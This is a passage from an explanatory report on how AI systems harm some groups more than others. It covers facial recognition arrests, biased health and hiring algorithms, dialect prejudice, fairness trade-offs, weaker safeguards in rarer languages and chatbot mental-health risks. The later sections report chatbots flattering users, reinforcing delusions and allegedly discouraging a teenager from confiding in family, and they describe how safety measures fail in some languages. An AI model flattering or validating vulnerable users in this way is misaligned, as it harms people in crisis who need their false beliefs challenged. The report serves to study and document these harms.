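By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had found at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. The ACLU's later list has 15. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the footage wasn't pregnant.

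False facial recognition matches have harmed white people too. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she alleges in her lawsuit that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest.

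These cases don't show the error rate for each group, and they are few compared with the total number of arrests made using face recognition. New York's police alone made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used the technology. Nobody knows how many of the people arrested were innocent, or how many pleaded guilty without learning how police found them.

Poor police work contributed to most of the known failures. In one case the surveillance picture was too poor to search, so a detective who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photograph of Harrelson. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers who treat a list of candidates as grounds for arrest instead of a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that an uncorroborated match can't justify an arrest,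 according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Better police procedure would protect everyone, especially the people the software mismatches most often.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to decide who needs them. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used tool had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims.

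The program didn't use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 percent.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

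Both findings hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. Patients who never see a specialist have lower bills, which the program treated as a sign that they needed less help.

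To estimate how many places Black patients lost this way, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

These figures come from a simulation, though people often quote them as if a hospital had made the change. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know when it chooses patients. The researchers also trained new programs on data available in advance, and those results are a more realistic guide. Changing only what the programs were trained to predict, from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions, raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 percent.

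The patients ranked highest by the program that predicted illness accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the program that predicted cost, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money has a reason to keep predicting cost. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

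The same fault can arise wherever the thing we care about is hard to record. Policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers patrol. Hiring software may predict managers' ratings, including any prejudice in them. More data would only help such a program predict the wrong thing more accurately.

### Prejudice picked up from text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. If people on the web often mock a dialect, the model's predictions about its speakers will tend to reflect that mockery. Developers then train the model further with human feedback, which discourages openly racist answers, but the people giving the feedback can only correct what they notice.

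In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice that such training might miss. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured which words the model was likely to produce next. They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects, and none of the prompts mentioned race.

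When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced words like "intelligent" and "ambitious", but when given text in African American English with no mention of race, it produced "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The 12 models in the study matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the researchers described the defendant as a murderer, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against it.

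Courts don't decide cases from tweets, so the trials show a tendency in the models, not how many people have been harmed. The models are also old, and the newest is GPT-4. A 2026 follow-up by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the paired tweets to test three newer models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They still gave worse ratings to African American English, and the difference grew when the two versions appeared side by side. This matters because employers make that sort of comparison when they rank candidates.

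Kondapally and colleagues then retrained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it rated the two versions side by side. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a related problem in six open models, which tended to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in dialect. The remedy that worked best in that study was adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so dialect prejudice may be weaker in those models or just harder to see. Safeguards such as filters against abusive language can also misread dialect.

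### What hiring audits find

Hiring software can learn bias from past hiring decisions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon learned to penalise résumés that contained the word "women's". Employers now use language models to assess applicants, and recent audits differ on which groups these models favour.

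The largest comparison of models copies a method that economists use to study human employers, in which they send out pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the name and count the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave such pairs to 14 language models with about 6,000 real job postings and asked whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended calling candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The gap among human employers was 1.6 points in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

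Every later model had no clear racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by as much as 3.01 points. Results for some of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
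| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for the prejudice in their training text and then moved towards neutrality. That fits OpenAI's models, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of how all models behaved then. The audit was also limited to one prompt, entry-level jobs and one-word answers. Still, 13 models didn't mark down Black applicants because of their names, which is evidence against the claim that language models generally do.

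An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, but Black men got lower ones. These differences could change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. A test for only race or only gender bias could miss this, because higher scores for Black women can offset lower scores for Black men in the average.

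*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a 2025 study by the hiring software company Eightfold, compared several language models with the company's own production hiring model on real résumés. It used the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. For the worst-off racial group, Eightfold's model scored 0.957 and the best language models scored 0.809 or lower. However, Eightfold was testing its own product, and a lower ratio doesn't by itself prove prejudice because real candidates, unlike the résumé pairs, also differ in qualifications.

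Having no gap between groups isn't proof of a good system either, since software that picks candidates at random would also pass a test for bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested whether screening tools could tell strong candidates from weak ones, and found that some that looked unbiased were only matching keywords.

The findings on names and on dialect can both be true. A name is an obvious signal of race, and developers have known for years that auditors would test it. Dialect is a subtler signal that would rarely appear in a résumé but could well appear in a recorded interview or a chat with a recruiting bot. An audit of names wouldn't detect its effect there.

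### Why fairness measures conflict

Even if developers fixed the data, chose the right target and removed every learned prejudice, their system could make more mistakes about one group, because common definitions of fairness conflict with each other. The dispute over these definitions began when ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, for wrongly marking Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races.

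Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. The argument needs four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that truly has the property, such as committing fraud.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who truly have it.
- The miss rate is the share of people with the property whom the system fails to flag.
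- The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system flags anyway.

Take a group of *N* people. It contains *pN* true cases, and the system catches *pN* × (1 − miss rate) of them. If precision is 60 percent, there are 40 wrongly flagged people for every 60 caught, and in general there are (1 − precision) / precision for each one caught. Multiplying gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* innocent people in the group gives Chouldechova's identity:

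*false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)*

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first isn't. The false positive rates must then differ. Here is an example with 1,000 people from each of two towns, where the system has a precision of 60 percent and a miss rate of 40 percent in both:

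| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of fraud | 10% | 30% |
| People who commit fraud | 100 | 300 |
| Caught | 60 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Innocent people | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 17.1% |

An innocent person in Southtown is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in Northtown, although a flag is equally reliable in both towns. The city could lower Southtown's false positive rate to 4.4 percent, but not while keeping both precision and the number of fraudsters caught there the same. If the system still catches 180 fraudsters in Southtown, precision rises to 85 percent, and a flag in Northtown becomes much weaker evidence than one in Southtown. If precision stays at 60 percent, the system can catch only about 47 of Southtown's 300 fraudsters.

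There are two ways out, equal base rates and perfect prediction, and neither is common. The conflict is mild when base rates are close, though, and it doesn't excuse every disparity. ProPublica's COMPAS data shows how to tell:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (a new offence on record within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
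| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |

The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. By the identity, the difference in base rates accounts for a factor of about 1.6. The score also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, which multiplies the ratio by another 1.4, while its slightly better precision for Black defendants lowers the ratio somewhat. The base rates therefore explain much, but not all, of the disparity.

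The base rate may itself be wrong. Police and courts record arrests and charges, not offences, so if officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, more of its offenders end up in the data. Using those records to measure offending would be the same mistake as using cost to measure illness, and the identity can't be used to detect it.

No system can satisfy every measure, so someone has to choose which ones to prioritize. For a fraud check that stops an innocent family's income, the false positive rate seems the most important, because it measures the risk to innocent people. For scarce medical help, it makes more sense to check whether equally sick people get equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

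### Screened more often and less able to refuse

All of these measures describe people a system has already checked. In the benefits example earlier, equal error rates still left one group with three times the risk because its members claimed benefits three times as often. Repeated checks widen the difference further. If one check in 1,000 wrongly flags someone, and the mistakes are independent, a person checked once a year has a 1 percent chance of a false flag over ten years, while a person checked every month has an 11 percent chance. In practice, someone who resembles a wanted man will probably be stopped repeatedly, so the same number of errors would fall on fewer people.

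The people checked most often are the least able to refuse. At the American border, citizens can decline face recognition, and the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. Non-citizens must take part, and the government keeps their photographs for 75 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Immigration officers also use face recognition to determine people's immigration status, and a false match could lead to detention or deportation.

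Shops can create the same imbalance by choosing where to install the cameras. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most people weren't white. Because of false matches, staff followed customers, threw them out or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were also more frequent in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Customers at these stores were therefore more likely to be scanned and more likely to be wrongly flagged when they were, and the two risks multiply.

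### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known disaster of this kind happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority began using a model in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave applicants higher scores if they didn't have Dutch nationality, and the officials got no explanation of why it had picked a case.

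The investigations that followed did far more damage than an ordinary audit. The authority could stop payments while it investigated, and it often demanded the whole benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. That could mean tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families received the largest benefits, so the largest demands fell on the families least able to repay them. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them from migrant families, and some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

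The algorithm was only part of this scandal. Officials had already been searching for fraud by nationality without the model, and once pulled the records of all applicants with Ghanaian nationality because they suspected a small number of them. The demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The model made some families more likely to be investigated, but the rules and the officials made an investigation ruinous. A perfectly even-handed model would therefore have spread the harm more equally, but would not have prevented it.

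### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam later tried to build a fraud model that avoided these mistakes. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the project, Smart Check, which was supposed to pick out welfare applications that needed closer review. Its developers used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a model whose reasoning people could inspect, consulted outside experts and presented the design to a council of welfare recipients, which opposed it.

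The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented this, presumably because other characteristics partly revealed a person's nationality. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the disparity nearly disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications, and it was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

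The pilot was too short to establish exactly how large the new bias was, but it shows that a correction that works on past cases may fail on new ones, when different people apply. Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the model before relying on it, and for stopping. If it had launched the corrected version straight away, it would have had a report showing that the system was fair and no pilot results to contradict it.

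### Are people any fairer?

Some defenders of these systems reply that people are prejudiced too, and often more so. This is a good reply and sometimes correct, but studies that directly compare people with these systems have found conflicting results.

The strongest evidence in favor of using algorithms comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases and simulated letting it decide whom to release. At the same jailing rate, crime by released defendants could fall by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could make these gains while also reducing racial disparities. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, and although the study addressed this problem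 by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, its results are still simulated.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave people recruited online short descriptions of 1,000 defendants that didn't mention race. The volunteers' pooled judgments about who would reoffend were right 67 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The false positive rates were 37 percent for Black and 27 percent for white defendants among the volunteers, and 40 and 25 percent for COMPAS. This is roughly what Chouldechova's identity would lead us to expect, because when base rates differ, equal predictive value conflicts with equal error rates whether people or software make the predictions.

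A common compromise is to let software make suggestions and have a person decide. In the hospital study, doctors saw the scores and chose whom to enrol, and 19.2 percent of the patients they enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. The doctors corrected very little of the bias, even though they had the patients' records.

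Having a person check face recognition results does not always make them more accurate. People are worse at recognising faces of other races than of their own, and today's software is probably more accurate than a typical person. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a human check can even lower accuracy in some cases, because the software fails on difficult faces that people also get wrong. In New York, a victim picked Trevis Williams out of a photo lineup after a false match by face recognition software, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the attacker she had first described.

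In hiring, the human gap of 1.6 points is smaller than GPT-3.5-turbo's but larger than that of several newer models, so an employer who switches to one of those newer models might well discriminate less. But the average doesn't show how the harm is spread across companies. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who ran the field experiment, found that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. An applicant whom a prejudiced recruiter turns down can try another company, where the recruiter may be fairer. If most companies buy the same screening software, an applicant it underrates will get the same low rating at all of them, even if the software is less biased than the average recruiter.

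## Safeguards that protect some users less

Chatbot developers try to prevent harmful output with safeguards such as training, filters and rules. These safeguards fail more often in some languages than in others. Even where they fail equally often for everyone, a bad answer can do far more damage to a suicidal teenager than to an office worker who asked the same question out of curiosity.

### How developers build safeguards

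Language models learn mostly from text in a few languages. English sources supplied over 92 percent of the training text for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, according to *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026). Developers then train the model on example conversations in which an assistant declines a dangerous request or points a distressed person towards help. When most of these examples are in English, the model gets little practice at responding this way in other languages.

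Researchers have looked inside models to see why safeguards work less well in rarer languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful requests in these languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns associated with safe behaviour in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages, but that the distinction doesn't lead to a refusal. If that is right, the problem may be fairly easy to fix. In the same study, researchers made models safer in rarer languages by adjusting how this internal signal triggers a refusal, without retraining the models.

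Training on human feedback steers a model towards answers that people rate highly. It has a similar weakness, because raters can judge only the languages and dialects they know. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that this training cut harmful output by about 45 percent in widely used languages but by only 20 percent in rarely used ones.

Filters are separate programs that check messages and block those they classify as harmful. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that for many languages, filters' training examples are largely machine translations from English. Children are poorly represented too. Much of what researchers know about how adults groom children online comes from chat logs between offenders and adults posing as children, almost all in English. A filter based on those logs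 might well miss what an offender writes to a real ten-year-old.

Developers are unlikely to fix a gap they haven't measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models covers refusals in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but pools the results into a single figure. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its harder refusal tests only in English.

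### Has the gap between languages closed?

Sabadin and colleagues recount an early study, from 2024, in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in rarely used languages as in widely used ones, even when users weren't trying to get it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, still describes models as much less safe in rarer languages, but its most striking figures come from GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

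The best evidence of a change is an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of safeguards in English and Korean. Its researchers gave 13 models the same harmful requests in ten languages and collected 81,900 responses. The models responded unsafely 24.5 percent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2 percent of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. That difference of 2.3 percentage points could easily be chance. But the average hides large differences between models:

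| Model | Unsafe rate in the rarer languages minus the rate in the common ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |

The two models with the widest gaps are small ones from 2024. Of the gaps above zero, only Mistral's is marked as statistically significant.

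For some models, English is now the least protected language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations by five companies, with some models tested at several settings. Twenty-two of the 61 failed most often in English, including every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. The researchers found that failure to understand the requests rarely explained Grok's lower rates in other languages. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, although their overall failure rates were only 4 to 7 percent.

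Both studies used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages that has been public since 2023. Developers may have trained their models on it, which could have narrowed the gap more for these requests than for others. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second set of requests, but that set is also public.

Small open models, which anyone can download and run, still show a wide gap between languages. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six of them in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. In 188,100 comparisons per model, they measured whether the model gave a higher probability to a reply that agreed with the user than to one that didn't. Models favoured the agreeing reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in five barely served languages, including Khmer, Lao and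 Burmese, than in widely used ones. The gap was about as large for dangerous topics, such as drug use, as for harmless ones.

Because the replies were written in advance, this doesn't show how often a model would actually flatter a Burmese speaker. Two of the six models, Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M, had almost no gap for a middle group of languages that includes Hindi and Tamil. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at those languages, which suggests that the gap comes from missing data, which developers can supply, rather than from the languages themselves.

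### Wrong answers to innocent questions

Refusal tests don't detect wrong answers to reasonable questions. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which would risk a drug-resistant infection. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines.

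Five of the models were small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer. They gave harmful answers 5 percent of the time in English and 38 percent in Hausa. The Hausa figure fell to 25 percent after the researchers settled a disagreement about whether unintelligible answers count as harmful. The sixth, a leading commercial model, gave no harmful answers in either language. The study is small and its raters often disagreed about harm, but they agreed that the commercial model was far more accurate in Hausa than the others. The people worst protected are therefore probably those who speak a rare language and don't have access to the best models.

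Other kinds of answer also vary with the language used. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, translated 100 emergencies into 29 languages. People rated each emergency's urgency consistently across languages, but models' ratings of the same emergency sometimes ranged from "not urgent" to "critical". *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

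Bad answers to people in poorer countries don't by themselves show a disparity. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and rated about one in five as high-risk. That rate is worrying, but the study had no comparison group in a rich country, and some of the conversations date from 2022.

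The gap in refusals has narrowed a great deal in the leading models but remains wide in small ones. The gap in accuracy is probably narrowing too. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 percent on a general knowledge test across 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, so it could have scored very low in only a few of them.

### Filters that block ordinary speech

Filters can also fail people by blocking harmless messages. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software trained on popular hate-speech datasets was up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Some of this bias came from the people who had labelled the training data. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably in. Another team found the same bias in five datasets that year. In 2021 researchers reported that a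 widely used toxicity score was higher for many drag queens' accounts than for those of white nationalists, because it counted joking insults between friends as abuse.

Sabadin and colleagues, who review this history, think over-blocking and missed abuse have the same cause, which is that filters respond to the words in a message rather than to what the message does. They tested five freely available filters in 11 languages. One set of messages was hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The other was harmless but resembled hate, such as a post quoting an insult in order to condemn it. Results for the two strongest filters:

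| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless messages flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful messages missed | PolyGuard: harmless messages flagged | PolyGuard: hateful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

False alarms are spread fairly evenly across languages, but the hate speech that the filters miss mostly affects speakers of Arabic and Hindi. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard did worse than the larger one in most languages but about as well in Arabic and Hindi, so better filters have so far widened the gap. Error rates would be much lower in everyday conversation, because Sabadin and colleagues chose messages that are easy to misread. Both filters were also built to check chatbot requests, not social media posts.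 The researchers' company sells its own safety systems.

Their simplest filter, a list of offensive words, recognised so little Arabic that it missed every hateful Arabic message. It also flagged only 4.3 percent of the harmless Arabic messages, compared with 52.7 percent of the harmless English ones, so false positives alone would make it seem to treat Arabic speakers far better than English speakers.

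It is less clear whether current filters still penalise African American English. Sabadin and colleagues found that the small Qwen3Guard flagged 52 percent of harmless English messages containing slurs that a group has reclaimed. Some of those messages are in the dialect, but the study didn't compare dialects directly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* notes that Black users find it hurtful when a model rewrites their dialect, but rewriting is a different problem from blocking. Leading chatbots now refuse very few harmless requests. On Anthropic's website, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent of them in tests across seven languages. Anthropic doesn't break that figure down by dialect, so the 2019 comparison needs repeating.

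### Why some users are in more danger

Telling someone that their suspicion makes sense is harmless if they are questioning a phone bill, but could be disastrous if they believe their family is poisoning them. Flattery, long conversations and chatbots' ability to stand in for human company make this kind of mistake more likely or more harmful.

Chatbots flatter users partly because of the human ratings described above, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Most users could laugh off the flattery, but a person losing touch with reality needs to have their false beliefs challenged.

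In long conversations the problem can build up. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages about a delusion, the delusion may be most of what it has to work with. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm in September 2026 are consistent with this:

| | Single messages: safe responses | Long conversations: appropriate throughout |
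|---|---|---|
| Model alone, as other companies can buy it | 99.3% | 60% |
| On Anthropic's own website, with added safety instructions | 100% | 94% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because one bad reply can make a whole conversation count as a failure, and the 60 percent has a margin of error of 14 points. The difference between the rows is more informative, because it suggests that a person in crisis may be much safer on Anthropic's website than in another company's app that uses the same model without similar instructions. Reviewers noticed that the model sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, although it still directed them to human support.

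Isolated users lack people who might notice that something is wrong. A friend might tell a user that an odd idea is nonsense, but a user without friends may go back to the chatbot instead. Children have less experience to judge a chatbot's answers by, and the chatbot usually can't reliably determine their age. Language can also add to the danger. Xu and Hu (2026) found in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B showed more stigma about mental illness when prompted in Chinese than in English.

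### How many people are at risk

The main published estimates come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it said that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. If the chatbot failed 1 percent of the suicidal group, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

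These figures are estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in distress, not how many it has harmed. About 5 percent of American adults seriously consider suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. OpenAI warned that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, which makes the estimates uncertain.

### The court cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of them. The company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

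The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a safeguard can work in most messages and still fail in critical ones.

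Adults have also sued. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, says that three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT convinced him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, alleged that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions about her, which would mean the harm reached someone who wasn't using the chatbot.

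Lawsuits give one side's account of the worst cases, and we can't use them to estimate how often chatbots cause deaths that wouldn't have happened otherwise. They also come from families who could read the chat logs, find a lawyer and sue in an American court. Similar harm to a Hausa speaker in Kano would probably never reach an American court.

### AI companions and loneliness

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in November 2026, found that a third had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In an 11-country survey by Young life, a Christian youth organisation, over a third had an AI companion, and most of them found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third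 of young people have an AI companion*).

Gallup questioned people only once, so its result can't show whether AI friends make people lonely, lonely people turn to AI, or something else, such as depression, bullying or a move to a new town, causes both. Most of the young people with AI companions also had close friends. About 93 percent of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one had an AI companion, more than three-quarters of companion users would still have a close friend.

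Experiments are better evidence of cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would normally give a chatbot.

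But 84 percent of the participants used AI mainly for productivity. The trial therefore suggests that ordinary use can replace some human contact, but it doesn't show how an AI friend affects a lonely teenager. Giving up that friend could help the teenager or take away their only confidant.

### Evidence that chatbots help

In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave a purpose-built therapy chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. Over four weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression, clearly more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas most people use chatbots without such supervision. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, though a realistic one for the many people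 who can't get a therapist.

The evidence for ordinary companion apps is weaker. A 2024 study surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what they would have done without it, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died. Still, a safeguard that ended every conversation about suicide would have cut these students off too. Closing the chat to protect one user in distress may leave another with nobody to talk to, particularly at night or when the local helpline doesn't offer their language.

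## People singled out for attack

Fraudsters, stalkers, repressive governments and armies choose their victims, whereas a biased hiring tool or an unreliable chatbot hurts people its makers did not intend to harm. Which groups are harmed most by deliberate attacks therefore depends mostly on whom the attackers want to rob, humiliate, control or kill. AI affects how many people they can reach and how closely they can tailor an attack to each one.

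### Cheaper attacks and the choice of victim

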